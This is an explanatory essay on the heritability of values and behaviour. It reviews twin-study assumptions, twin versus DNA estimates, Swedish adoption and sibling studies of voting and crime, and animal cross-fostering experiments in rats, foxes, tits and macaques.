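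Genetic influence on authoritarianism has been found in more than one country and age group. *The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation* (Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports it in Norwegian twins born between 1945 and 1960. This influence does not rule out change. A twin study that Petrova (2026) describes in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs* suggests that schooling may directly lower authoritarianism a little.

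### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these estimates depend on assumptions about twins and their parents. To show how much each assumption matters, the table lists the estimates Falconer's equations would give if one assumption failed at a time. It uses the invented value from the worked example, which has a true heritability of 0.40 and a true shared environment of 0.10.

| What goes wrong | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Estimated heritability | Estimated shared environment |
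|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| More similar surroundings add 0.05 to identical twins' correlation | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The two parents' relevant genes correlate 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Half of the genetic influence comes from combinations of variants that only identical twins share | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Passive gene–environment correlation adds 0.05 to both correlations | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

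Critics most often attack the equal-environments assumption, that shared surroundings make identical and fraternal twins alike to the same degree. People do treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, but this biases the estimate only if the treatment affects the value being studied and isn't just a response to the twins' genetically similar behaviour. Dressing twins alike, for example, probably doesn't affect their politics. But identical twins may also spend more time together, share more friends and talk each other into the same opinions, which is a more serious worry for studies of values than for studies of height.

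Parents who resemble each other cause the opposite bias. Their fraternal twins are more alike genetically, so the equations overstate the effect of the home. In the German study of children's values, mothers and fathers correlated 0.28 for stimulation and 0.24 for security, but close to zero for benevolence. These figures measure similarity in values, and the parents' genes will be less alike if their values are similar only because they come from similar backgrounds. The researchers' model allowed for similarity between parents. A study of twins alone can't do this, and will tend to underestimate heritability most for the values on which couples agree.

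The genetic effects on benevolence don't all simply add together. Identical twins in the German study correlated 0.45 and fraternal twins about 0.10. From these figures, Falconer's equations would give a heritability of about 0.70 and an impossible shared environment of −0.25. The researchers' model allowed for effects from combinations of genetic variants and gave a heritability of 0.40, more than half of which came from such combinations. Parents can't pass most of these combinations on intact, because each child gets a new mixture of genes. A child may therefore have a genetic tendency to be kind that neither parent has.

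The criminologists Callie Burt and Ronald Simons called for an end to heritability studies of crime because of problems like these. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Heritability Studies* (2014), they argued that violations of the assumptions lead researchers to overestimate the influence of genes and underestimate that of the environment. Barnes, Wright and colleagues replied in *Demonstrating the validity of twin research in criminology* that the call was premature and misleading. They wrote that the objections were forty years old, that researchers had tested them in many ways, and that violating the assumptions did not invalidate the results.

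*B-B-B-Behavior Genetics and Criminology*, a post on the website Genetics Human Agency, criticises criminologists for ignoring possible genetic influences for years, and behavioural geneticists for sometimes running twin studies without much thought about their purpose or assumptions. The post also points out that the studies Burt and Simons criticised did more than estimate heritability.

Both sides may be partly right. In the second row of the table, a small violation of the equal-environments assumption raises the heritability estimate from 0.40 to 0.50, so a sceptic who expected zero would still be wrong. But the same violation halves the estimate for shared environment, from 0.10 to 0.05. Twin studies therefore give much better evidence that genes matter than that the home has no effect.

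### The gap between twins and DNA

Geneticists can also estimate heritability without twins. They test the DNA of many unrelated people and see whether those who happen to share slightly more genetic variants also have slightly more similar traits. Because this method doesn't compare twins, it doesn't rely on the equal-environments assumption.

Heritability estimates from DNA are almost always lower than those from twins, a gap that geneticists call missing heritability. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev gives two examples in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*. For height, the DNA estimate is 45 per cent and twin estimates are 70 to 80 per cent. For behavioural problems, the figures are 6 per cent and 58 per cent.

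The DNA method misses some genetic influences, which explains part of the gap. It usually covers only common variants and variants that tend to be inherited with them, and it leaves out effects that depend on combinations of variants. Rare variants probably explain much of the gap for height, because it is hard to see how a more similar upbringing could make identical twins so much more alike in height than fraternal twins.

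It is less clear that rare variants could explain why the DNA estimate for behavioural problems is only about a tenth of the twin estimate. Twin studies may overestimate the heritability of such traits, although differences in measurement could also contribute to the gap. Parents often report on their children's behaviour, and a mother may describe identical twins similarly because she thinks of them as alike. Gusev argues that missing heritability can also arise within twin research, particularly for traits in which genes and culture interact in complex ways.

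The gap between twin and DNA estimates for values could fall anywhere between the gaps for height and behavioural problems. If twin studies put the heritability of a value at 0.40, a gap like the one for height would imply a DNA estimate of about 0.24, and one like that for behavioural problems would imply about 0.04. Values seem closer to behavioural problems, since people learn both in families and researchers measure both with questionnaires. But a low DNA estimate would be only a rough minimum for heritability, for the same reasons that the figure for height is too low.

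DNA estimates can also be too high. People whose ancestors came from the same region share some variants and often a culture too, so their values may be alike even if the variants have no effect on them. Comparing siblings largely removes this problem. Each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants, so if siblings who share more variants also have more similar values, family background is unlikely to be the cause. But siblings differ only slightly in how much they share, so researchers would need very large samples of siblings who had answered good questions about their values.

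### A defensible range

For broad values in the wealthy countries where researchers have studied them, a heritability between 0.2 and 0.5 is defensible. The German average for single values was 0.26 before any correction, and an extra similarity of only 0.03 in identical twins' surroundings could lower it to 0.20. At the upper end, the two broad dimensions had heritabilities of 0.41 and 0.47. Correcting for measurement error would raise both above 0.5, but allowing for slightly unequal environments would bring them back to about 0.5. Figures such as 66 per cent for binding moral concerns come from models that remove measurement error but still assume equal environments for identical and fraternal twins, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. If DNA studies of values turn out like those of behavioural problems, the whole range will need to be lowered.

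Shared environment probably accounts for between 0 and 15 per cent of the variance in most values, and only part of that comes from parents. For religious values, 20 to 40 per cent is more plausible, even if partner similarity and passive correlation inflate the higher estimates. If shared environment accounts for 8 per cent of the variance, a home two standard deviations above average in whatever promotes a value should raise a child's score by 2 × √0.08, or about 0.57 standard deviations. If it accounts for 37 per cent, as Button and colleagues found for religious values in young adults, the expected rise is 1.22 standard deviations.

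## What happens when children are raised by other parents

Unlike adopted children, children in twin studies don't change homes, so the shared-environment estimates from these studies only imply how much a better home should change a child. For decades, Sweden has kept registers that cover adopted children and their biological and adoptive parents, so researchers can compare what the children went on to do with what both sets of parents did. Adoption studies in which people report their attitudes are rarer and much smaller.

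### Political attitudes after 30

Plomin and Caplan expect parents' influence to fade once children run their own lives, so the best test is to study adults. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, which studied families with offspring over 30, found non-genetic influence from both mothers and fathers on most of the seven attitudes it measured. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism. The home that parents provided had the most effect on political orientation and egalitarianism.

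Two of these results fit the twin evidence poorly. Twin studies find that the home influences religion most strongly, yet here religiousness was among the traits most influenced by genes. Age may explain some of this, because Button and colleagues stopped at young adulthood, when the share of variation due to family had only begun to fall. Caplan would add that parents influence which church their children belong to more than how religious they are. A trait could also have the largest genetic effect of the seven and still depend a good deal on upbringing.

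Egalitarianism is harder to explain. In the German twin families, parents had a negligible non-genetic influence on social dominance orientation, which is close to the opposite of egalitarianism. But the two teams measured slightly different things, and 394 families is a small sample for ranking seven attitudes. The study provides stronger evidence that upbringing still influences attitudes after age 30 than it does about which attitudes are influenced most.

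### Voting and standing for office

The Swedish registers offer far larger samples, but they record what people do and not what they think. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, looked at who stood as a candidate in ten rounds of parliamentary, county and municipal elections between 1982 and 2014. They had about 10,000 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980, and about two million people of the same ages who grew up with their biological parents. For the ordinary families they estimated

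child stands = β₀ + β₁ × (parent stood)

and for the adoptees

child stands = α₀ + α₁ × (biological parent stood) + α₂ × (adoptive parent stood).

α₁ measures influences before birth, through genes and the womb, and α₂ measures influences after it. In an ordinary family the biological parents also raise the child, so if the method works, α₁ and α₂ should add up to β₁. Suppose 2 per cent of people whose parents never stood become candidates, against 5 per cent of those with a parent who did, so that β₁ is 3 percentage points. If influences before and after birth matter equally, an adoptee with a candidate among only the biological or only the adoptive parents has a 3.5 per cent chance of standing, and an adoptee with one on each side has a 5 per cent chance.

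People were more than twice as likely to stand for office if a parent had done so. For adoptees, biological and adoptive parents had equally large effects, which together roughly matched the effect of parents in ordinary families.

The researchers then looked for what explained these effects. Neither intelligence nor traits related to leadership, as measured by the Swedish army's tests of conscripts, accounted for the biological parents' effect. Education did not account for the adoptive parents' effect. The link between adoptive mothers and their daughters was strong, which suggests that girls were following an example. Fewer than 1 per cent of Swedish voters stand for office in a typical election, and many people may never seriously consider it unless someone close to them has done it. This fits Byrnes's idea that parents make a lasting difference when they introduce a child to something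 the child would otherwise have missed.

Both sets of parents also influence voting, which is much more common. In *Prebirth factors, postbirth factors, and voting* (Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson, 2014), adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote. Perhaps children who inherit an inclination to vote will do so whatever their adoptive family does, so the family's habits matter mainly for children who don't inherit it.

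People vote and stand for office for many reasons, and a register doesn't show whether a candidate wanted to help the neighbourhood or to be important.

### Criminal convictions

For a long time, adoption studies seemed to show that adoptive parents had no influence on crime. The largest study covered 14,427 Danish adoptions between 1924 and 1947. Adoptees' convictions for property crime were correlated with their biological parents' convictions, but their convictions for violence were not. Neither was correlated with their adoptive parents' convictions. A review published by the American National Academies described the lack of a link with adoptive parents as odd, because the adoptive parents' records had mattered in an earlier analysis of adoptees from Copenhagen alone. Nobody had explained why the effect disappeared in the larger sample.

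*The Origins of Intergenerational Associations in Crime* (Hjalmarsson and Lindquist, 2011) used 35 years of crime data on adopted sons born in Sweden between 1943 and 1967. The criminal records of both biological and adoptive parents predicted whether a son had a conviction. When Hjalmarsson and Lindquist repeated the analysis with only three years of data, as the Danish researchers had, the adoptive parents' effect fell to zero. The Danish result may therefore be due to the short record, in which many people with a criminal past appeared to have none.

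For sons with two or more offences, the adoptive home seemed to matter more than factors before birth, and adoptive mothers mattered especially. The researchers found little sign that a criminal adoptive parent did more harm to a son who also had a criminal biological parent. However, a well-educated adoptive mother seemed to weaken the link between the biological parents' crimes and the son's.

Kendler, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Criminal offending and the family environment*, describe similar results from their earlier study of 18,070 Swedish adoptees. Convictions among both biological and adoptive relatives predicted an adoptee's convictions. So did divorce, death, and alcohol or drug abuse in the adoptive home, none of which could have affected the child through inherited genes. Agencies had matched children only slightly to homes like those of their biological families, with a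 correlation of 0.12 between the risks in the biological and adoptive families.

### Siblings who grew up in different homes

These studies compare adoptees with one another. Kendler and colleagues' newer study compared adoptees with their siblings who were not adopted. The researchers searched the registers for families in which at least one biological parent was "high-risk", meaning they had a criminal conviction, an alcohol disorder or a record of drug abuse. In each family, at least one child had gone to adoptive parents before the age of five and at least one had grown up with the biological parents. They found 1,176 such sets of full siblings.

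Of the siblings who stayed at home, 41.0 per cent were convicted of a crime after they turned 15, against 26.6 per cent of those who were adopted. After adjustment for sex and the parents' ages, the hazard ratio was 0.56, which means that at any given age, adopted siblings with no conviction so far were convicted at 56 per cent of the rate of their siblings at home. The researchers repeated the comparison with 3,085 sets of half-siblings and got 0.60.

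| Hazard ratio for conviction, adopted against home-reared | Full siblings | Half-siblings |
|---|---|---|
| All sets, adjusted | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| One high-risk biological parent | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Two high-risk biological parents | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| No high-risk adoptive parent | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A high-risk adoptive parent | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Exactly one lifetime conviction | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Five or more lifetime convictions | 0.40 | 0.56 |

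Children with two high-risk biological parents benefited most from being adopted. Kendler and colleagues conclude that a good home helps children at the highest familial risk most. This may be true, but the children who stayed with two such parents probably had worse homes than those who stayed with one. Adopted and non-adopted siblings would then have grown up in more different homes, and the benefit of adoption would be larger even if good parenting helped every child equally. The voting study avoids this problem because the biological mothers who did not vote had no part in raising any of the adoptees.

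The benefit nearly disappeared when an adoptive parent was also high-risk. There were few such families, so the figure of 0.90 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.66 to 1.22. Still, it suggests that the children benefited from the kind of people who adopted them, and that adoption by itself did little.

Harris would attribute this to the children's new friends instead. The researchers tried to account for friends by measuring how many people of about the same age in each child's neighbourhood, an area of roughly 1,000 residents, were later convicted. This adjustment raised the hazard ratio for full siblings only from 0.57 to 0.62 and barely changed it for half-siblings. The result counts against Harris's theory but doesn't refute it, because neighbourhood is a crude measure of a child's friends. Even a rough neighbourhood has some well-behaved groups that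 a child could join.

A more recent Swedish comparison found a somewhat smaller benefit. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,254 full siblings born between 1950 and 1980 whose parents had a history of mental illness, suicide or crime. Of the adopted siblings, 26.1 per cent had a conviction for a violent or property crime, compared with 34.0 per cent of the others, a hazard ratio of 0.66. Both studies used Swedish registers covering overlapping years, so they may include many of the same families.

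Liao and colleagues also followed the siblings' children. The adoptees' children acquired convictions at 85 per cent of their cousins' rate. Any effect that reaches the next generation can't have ended when the adoptees left home. However, people who grow up in better homes may marry different people, who contribute genes as well as parenting.

### Callous behaviour in two-year-olds

Some children feel little guilt or empathy and have shallow emotions. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits, and they predict serious antisocial behaviour later. They are closer to values than a criminal conviction is, because most people's concern for others depends on minding when they hurt someone. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites a review of twin studies that estimated the heritability of these traits at between 42 and 68 per cent.

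Hyde, Waller and colleagues (2016), in *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors*, studied 561 American adoptive families. They asked the biological mothers about any history of severe antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, they observed how often the adoptive mothers used positive reinforcement, such as praise. At 27 months they measured the children's callous behaviour.

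Adopted children whose biological mothers had been antisocial were more callous, although they had little or no contact with those mothers. Children whose adoptive mothers used more positive reinforcement were less callous, and when the adoptive mother used a lot of it, the biological mother's history made less difference. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a later review, describes this protection as complete at high levels of reinforcement.

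A companion study of the same families traced part of the inherited risk through early fearlessness. Fearless biological mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months, and those children tended to be callous at 27 months. Very positive parenting weakened this sequence too. Biological mothers who had little interest in being close to others (low affiliation) also had more callous children, but the study did not find that the children's own sociability at 18 months explained that link.

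Adoption rules out the possibility that praise only appears to help because warm mothers pass on genes for warmth, but children may also influence how much their mothers praise them. Suppose some children of antisocial mothers don't inherit the risk and become affectionate toddlers, so their adoptive mothers praise them more. Praise would then seem to have protected these children from callousness, even though it was only a response to their good behaviour. Observing the mothers nine months before measuring callousness helps, but children's temperament is already visible at 18 months. Researchers would need to change how parents use reward and measure the effect on children. The children were also only two when callousness was measured, so these results don't show whether any protection lasts.

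### How a large effect can coexist with a small share of variance

The siblings' results look hard to reconcile with the low shared-environment estimates from twin studies. Comparing the two requires a common scale. Geneticists often create one by assuming that everyone has a liability, an underlying tendency towards some outcome, and that these liabilities follow a bell curve across the population. People whose liability exceeds a threshold have the outcome, in this case a conviction.

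The threshold lies 0.23 standard deviations above the home-reared siblings' average if 41.0 per cent of them exceed it, and 0.63 above the adopted siblings' average if 26.6 per cent of them do. Because the threshold is the same for both groups, the adopted siblings' average liability must be about 0.40 standard deviations lower.

The earlier formula for the benefit of a better home can also be used to calculate how much homes must differ to produce a given reduction in liability. If shared environment accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in liability, a home one standard deviation better lowers a child's liability by √0.10, or about 0.32 standard deviations. A reduction of 0.40 standard deviations then requires homes that differ by 0.40/0.32, or about 1.3 standard deviations.

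| Shared-environment share | Effect of a home 1 standard deviation better | Difference between homes needed for a shift of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.0 standard deviations |

A difference of 1.3 standard deviations is large but believable. It is the difference between a home at the 16th percentile and one at about the 60th. As a rough check, 46.5 per cent of the biological couples in the study by Liao and colleagues had received social welfare at some time, compared with 8.8 per cent of the adoptive couples. If receiving welfare is treated as a liability in the same way, this is also a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Welfare is only one sign of what a home is like, and the couples differed in much else, including education, mental illness and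 crime.

A shared-environment share of 1 per cent, as in the bottom row, implies a gap of four standard deviations. That would be enormous if the quality of homes followed a bell curve, but bad homes may be rare and most of the rest much alike. Suppose one home in ten raises a child's liability by 0.40 and the other nine have no effect. The variance due to homes is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.40², or about 0.014. Twin researchers would report a shared environment of just over 1 per cent and might well conclude that families hardly matter. Yet moving a child from a harmful home to one of the others would cut the chance of a conviction from 41 to 27 per cent.

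Both calculations assume that liability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups of siblings as in the general population. They also assume that the siblings were alike on average before they parted, so that the whole difference comes from their homes. The table also assumes that a given improvement in a home helps by the same amount however bad the home was. Finally, it assumes that the twin estimate concerns the same outcome in a population that includes high-risk homes. Twin researchers who recruit volunteers may miss many such families, which would lower their estimate of the home's influence.

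Caplan could accept most of this, because his claim is about "vaguely normal" families. If nine homes in ten are interchangeable, ordinary parents can relax. But a home counted as high-risk if just one parent had a conviction or a drink or drug problem, and many such homes fall well short of the severe abuse and neglect that Plomin sets aside.

### The narrow range of adoptive homes

Swedish agencies screened adoptive parents for health, personality and the stability of their marriage, and far more couples applied than there were children to place. In the families that Liao and colleagues studied, 5.1 per cent of adoptive couples had a criminal record, compared with 42.2 per cent of the biological couples. But in 41.5 per cent of the adoptive homes, at least one parent had received a psychiatric diagnosis at some time.

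Homes explain less of the variation between children when the homes themselves are more alike. Suppose shared environment explains 10 per cent of the variance in the whole population, but the standard deviation among adoptive homes is half that among homes in general. The variance due to homes then falls to a quarter, from 0.10 to 0.025, while the other 0.90 stays the same. Shared environment now accounts for 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7 per cent, of the variance, and unrelated children in the same adoptive home will correlate at only 0.027. Taking that figure as the effect of upbringing in general would understate the effect almost fourfold.

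The narrow range of adoptive homes matters less for the studies of voting, candidacy and convictions that compare adoptees by whether their adoptive parents voted, ran for office or had a conviction. These studies estimate how much difference the parent's behaviour makes, and the narrow range makes that estimate less precise without pushing it towards zero. The estimate could still mislead if the worst homes do disproportionate harm, because few adoptees grow up in them.

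The sibling comparisons have the opposite limitation. They span a wide range, from a high-risk home to a carefully chosen one, so they provide little evidence about the effect of moving a child from an average home to a good one. Liao and colleagues also point out that few programmes change a child's surroundings so thoroughly or for so long.

### Other explanations for the gap between siblings

Parents did not choose at random which child to give up for adoption. If they gave up the more difficult babies, which Kendler and colleagues think is more likely than the reverse, the true benefit of adoption would be larger than it looks. If they gave up the easier ones, it would be smaller. Liao and colleagues tested this in several ways. They looked separately at mothers under 21 who had their firstborn adopted, since these mothers had no older child to compare the baby with, and found much the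 same pattern. Babies who were small for their stage of pregnancy were no more likely to be adopted than others. Later-born children were adopted more often among full siblings, and earlier-born children among half-siblings, but adoption was associated with fewer convictions in both groups.

These checks make it unlikely that the whole gap is explained by which child the parents gave up, but they can't rule out changes in the parents' lives. A couple might give up a baby born during their worst year and keep one born after the father had stopped drinking. The child who stayed would then have had a better home than the parents' records suggest, and the comparison would understate what adoption can do.

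In any one pair of siblings, the child who stayed may have inherited more risk than the one who left. Over more than a thousand families, such differences should average out, unless they affected which child left.

The police may also treat children from comfortable homes more leniently. Kendler and colleagues argue that this should matter most for crimes that seldom lead to a conviction and for people with only one or two offences. But they found that adoption was associated with a larger reduction among people with five or more convictions than among those with one, and with an especially large reduction for homicide, which the police rarely overlook. Liao and colleagues also found a difference that does not depend on the police. Psychologists interviewed nearly all Swedish men at about 18 and rated their emotional stability, leadership potential and suitability for military service on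 a nine-point scale. Adopted men scored 0.75 points higher than their full brothers who grew up at home. The standard deviation of such a scale is about 2, so the difference is a little under 0.4 standard deviations, close to the shift in liability to crime.

Conditions before birth complicate claims about genes more than claims about homes. Siblings have the same biological mother, so her habits in pregnancy contribute to the gap between them only if those habits changed between pregnancies. But when a biological mother's antisocial behaviour predicts callousness in a child she never raised, as in the study by Hyde and colleagues, the link might be due to smoking, drinking or drug use during pregnancy as well as to genes. For crime, some evidence suggests that genes account for most of the link. If conditions before birth mattered a great deal, biological mothers' criminal records should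 predict their sons' convictions better than biological fathers' records do, but Hjalmarsson and Lindquist found that they predicted them equally well.

The most serious limitation is that criminal convictions measure behaviour rather than values. An adopted man may avoid conviction because his adoptive father found him a job, or because he drinks less or controls his temper better, and he may care no more about his neighbours than his brother does. Emotional stability and leadership potential are not values either. The home clearly changed how these people lived. It may also have changed what they cared about, since years of ordinary work and family life give a person different things to lose, but conviction records don't show whether a man avoids stealing because he thinks it is wrong or because he no longer needs to steal.

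## What happens when animals are raised by other mothers or other species

Animal experiments can avoid two weaknesses of human adoption studies, in which children seldom go to homes at random and the homes are fairly alike. Researchers can choose which newborns to move, and can even place them with another species, so the carers differ far more than any two human families do. But they can't ask a rat or a fox what it cares about, so they have to infer its priorities from its behaviour.

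### Rat pups and their foster mothers

Some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others. These high-licking mothers also tend to nurse with an arched back, which gives the pups room to move between nipples. In *Maternal Care, Gene Expression, and the Transmission of Individual Differences*, Meaney (2001) describes how his laboratory watched mothers for the first eight days after birth and picked out those at least one standard deviation above or below the average on both habits. The two groups spent the same amount of time with their pups, and the pups weighed the same at weaning, so the low-licking mothers were not neglectful. Yet as adults, the offspring of high-licking mothers released less stress hormone when alarmed, explored open spaces more, and started eating sooner in an unfamiliar place.

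Since this could be genetic, Francis and colleagues (1999), in *Nongenomic transmission across generations of maternal behavior and stress responses*, swapped newborn pups between the two kinds of mother. Moving whole litters can change how a mother behaves, so they moved no more than 2 of the 12 pups in any litter. The pups grew up to resemble the mother who had reared them. Those born to low-licking mothers but reared by high-licking ones were less fearful than pups reared by low-licking mothers, including those born to high-licking mothers. The daughters later licked their own pups as much or as little as the mother who had reared them.

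The team got the same result without moving any pups to another mother. If researchers take pups away for a few minutes each day, a low-licking mother licks them more. These pups grew up as calm as the offspring of high-licking mothers, and the daughters became high-licking mothers. The review *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function* reports that stroking the pups of low-licking mothers with a paintbrush every day can reverse the effects of low licking on their behaviour.

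Other traits depend on both mothers. In *Maternal Programming of Sexual Behavior*, researchers moved pups between mothers within six hours of birth and later measured how readily the females took up the mating posture. The birth mother and the rearing mother each had a significant effect. Females whose birth and rearing mothers were both low-licking scored higher than every other group. Invented scores illustrate how this differs from other possible results.

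| What affects the score | Born to low, reared by low | Born to low, reared by high | Born to high, reared by low | Born to high, reared by high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rearing mother | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the birth mother | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Both, and their effects add up | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| One high-licking mother, at either stage, is enough | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In each of the last two rows, the birth mother and the rearing mother both have an average effect of 10 points. But in the last row, being reared by a high-licking rather than a low-licking mother lowers a pup's score by 20 points if its birth mother was low-licking and makes no difference if its birth mother was high-licking. The averages don't show this, much as heritability figures don't show Lewontin's crossing lines.

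Studies of mice have found similar results even when the two groups differ genetically. BALBc mice, an inbred strain, are extremely fearful, but much less so when reared by mothers of the C57 strain, which lick their pups about twice as often. Umemura, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice*, swapped pups between ordinary mice and a mutant strain whose females make poor mothers. As adults, ordinary females reared by mutants spent less time nursing and licking pups, and mutants reared by ordinary mothers did better on most measures of maternal behaviour.

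Meaney uses BALBc mice to explain why parental care can look unimportant in statistics. Normally, BALBc mothers rear BALBc pups, and both the genes and the care make the pups timid. Once you know a mouse's strain, learning how its mother treated it adds almost nothing to a prediction of its timidity. A regression would therefore give the care little weight, even though changing it makes the mouse bolder. This is another example of passive gene–environment correlation, which researchers can remove in mice by swapping pups between strains.

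Fostering can itself change the care that pups receive. *Maternal care affects the phenotype of a rat model for schizophrenia* reports that in one line of rats, cross-fostered pups got less arched-back nursing than pups whose own mothers kept them. Some apparent effects of a particular foster mother may therefore come from the disruption of fostering. Moving only 2 pups in 12 was a precaution against this, and Meaney reports that high-licking mothers continued to lick more than low-licking ones whichever pups they had.

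### Tame and aggressive foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment on inherited temperament, breeding foxes from fur farms for friendliness to people. Lyudmila Trut worked with him and later led the project. Most of the first foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both. In each generation, according to *Human Social Evolution*, the breeders selected about the tamest 10 per cent. *Red fox genome assembly identifies genomic regions* reports that the tame line has been bred for over 50 generations and that its foxes are eager to interact with people from a very young age. A second line, bred for aggression from the late 1960s, has passed 40 generations.

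The researchers placed fox kits from tame mothers in the litters of aggressive mothers, and vice versa, to test whether kits learn their behaviour towards people from the mother who raises them. Simpson (2020) recounts in *Fear and Foxes* that the kits behaved towards people like their genetic parents, not their foster mothers. Trut also transplanted embryos between the tame and aggressive lines and got much the same result, so conditions in the womb are not a good explanation either.

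One reason rearing mattered so much in rats and so little in foxes is how the researchers chose their animals. They picked rat mothers that differed in a kind of care that affects fearfulness. The foxes came from lines that decades of breeding had made genetically different, and there is no particular reason to think that a tame vixen does anything for her kits that would make them like people. If both kinds of foster mother treat kits the same in the ways that affect tameness, swapping them can't reveal what upbringing does. The exchange shows that living with a tame vixen does not tame an aggressive kit, but it leaves open what would happen if a person fed and stroked that kit every day from birth.

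But genetic distance can't be the whole story, since BALBc and C57 mice are also genetically distinct strains and fostering still moved the mice.

The speed of the change also needs some qualification, because Belyaev did not start with wild animals. The founders' ancestors had lived on farms for about 50 years, and some of them came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes that would reproduce in captivity. Still, his tame foxes differ enormously from the founders, and he produced that difference by choosing parents, without needing a new way of raising kits. The institute in Novosibirsk later repeated the selection with mink and grey rats. Changing what animals inherit can therefore greatly change the behaviour of a species, even where changing the foster mother has no effect.

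### Tits that grow up in the wrong nest

Tore Slagsvold and colleagues have swapped eggs between the nests of blue tits and great tits in Norwegian woods, so that the chicks are raised by the other species but otherwise live wild. The two species look for food in different places. In *Social learning in birds and its role in shaping a foraging niche*, Slagsvold and Wiebe (2011) found that cross-fostered birds shifted towards the feeding sites of their foster species, and that the shift lasted for life. It was larger in great tits, which are the less specialised feeders, according to *Learning the ecological niche*. In *Vertical and horizontal transmission of nest site preferences in titmice*, Slagsvold, Kleiven and colleagues (2013) offered the birds small or large nestboxes, and the fostered birds' choices also shifted towards those of their foster species.

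Upbringing also changed the mate preferences of some great tits, and choice of mate is about as close to a basic drive as anything these experiments measure. Eriksen (2011), in *Song Learning in Oscine Songbirds*, reports that great tits raised by blue tits sang blue tit song as well as their own and took a sexual interest in blue tits. A few cross-fostered great tits paired with cross-fostered blue tits. *Sexual imprinting and the origin of obligate brood parasitism in birds* describes some great tits so strongly imprinted that they attracted or accepted no mate of their own species.

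Eriksen also studied pied flycatchers raised by blue tits or great tits. The males mixed tit song into their own, and did so more if they had shared the nest with tit chicks, but they still courted flycatchers as usual. A few weeks with foster parents therefore changed their song but had no detectable effect on their choice of mate. Slagsvold and Wiebe suggest that mate recognition in flycatchers has a strong genetic basis, perhaps involving genes on the sex chromosomes.

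Blue tits line their nests with more feathers than great tits do. Females of both species kept roughly to their own species' habit whichever species raised them, though all the fostered birds used fewer feathers than usual. This may have nothing to do with instinct. Chicks hatch after their parents have finished building, so the fostered females had never watched any bird build a nest.

Researchers near Barcelona recently tested the feeding results by filming what 47 great tits were fed as nestlings and what they later fed their own chicks. Birds whose parents had specialised in caterpillars were no more likely to do so themselves, and a few of the correlations were negative. This does not contradict the Norwegian experiment, because great tit parents differ from one another much less than they differ from blue tits. The narrow range of carers may have made upbringing look weak, as it does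 in studies of adoptive homes. Alternatively, tits may learn where to feed after they leave the nest, which the researchers did not film.

The samples are also smaller than they first appear, because most young birds die or settle elsewhere. In Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues (2002), *Mate choice and imprinting in birds studied by cross-fostering in the wild*, 12 per cent of 155 great tits raised by blue tits (about 19 birds) turned up the following year, compared with 13 per cent of 196 controls. The study of brood parasitism, however, found that far fewer fostered birds than controls settled locally. If the most confused birds leave or die, studying only those that remain will make the effects of fostering look milder than they are.

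### Rhesus monkeys and their peaceable companions

Monkeys in a group often fight, and the opponents sometimes reconcile afterwards through friendly contact. Stumptail macaques do this a great deal, while rhesus macaques seldom do. De Waal and Ren (1988), in *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques*, found that stumptails reconcile in every kind of relationship, whether or not the two animals usually spend time together.

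De Waal and Johanowicz (1993), in *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*, housed young rhesus monkeys with young stumptails for five months. Other rhesus monkeys of the same age and sex went through the same procedure without meeting a stumptail. In the monkeys that lived with stumptails, the share of fights that ended in reconciliation gradually tripled, and it stayed high once the rhesus monkeys lived only with one another.

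Of all the animal results, this one looks most like a change in a value, because the new habit outlasted the tutors and carried over to different partners. De Waal and Johanowicz suggest that contact with a more relaxed species had changed the monkeys' "social attitude". A more modest reading is also possible, because grooming and aggression both fell over time, so the monkeys may have had fewer fights to make up after. If a group went from 100 fights with 10 reconciliations to 50 fights with 15, the share of fights ending in reconciliation would triple, but the number of reconciliations would rise by only half. The monkeys also reconciled occasionally before they met the stumptails, who therefore made an existing habit more common.

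Macaques also show that family resemblance can have causes other than genes. A mother's rank predicts her daughter's future rank almost perfectly, but *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* explains that the daughter learns her rank by screaming during squabbles and finding out against whom her mother and sisters will back her up. If their relatives are removed, dominant females can no longer hold their rank.

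### Wolves and chimpanzees among people

Wolves raised by hand from their first days are far tamer than wild ones, which lets researchers study how they still differ from dogs. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and his colleagues in Budapest let hand-raised wolves and dogs learn to get food, then made the task impossible. The dogs soon turned to look at the person with them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. Many people took this to mean that dogs had evolved to ask humans for help.

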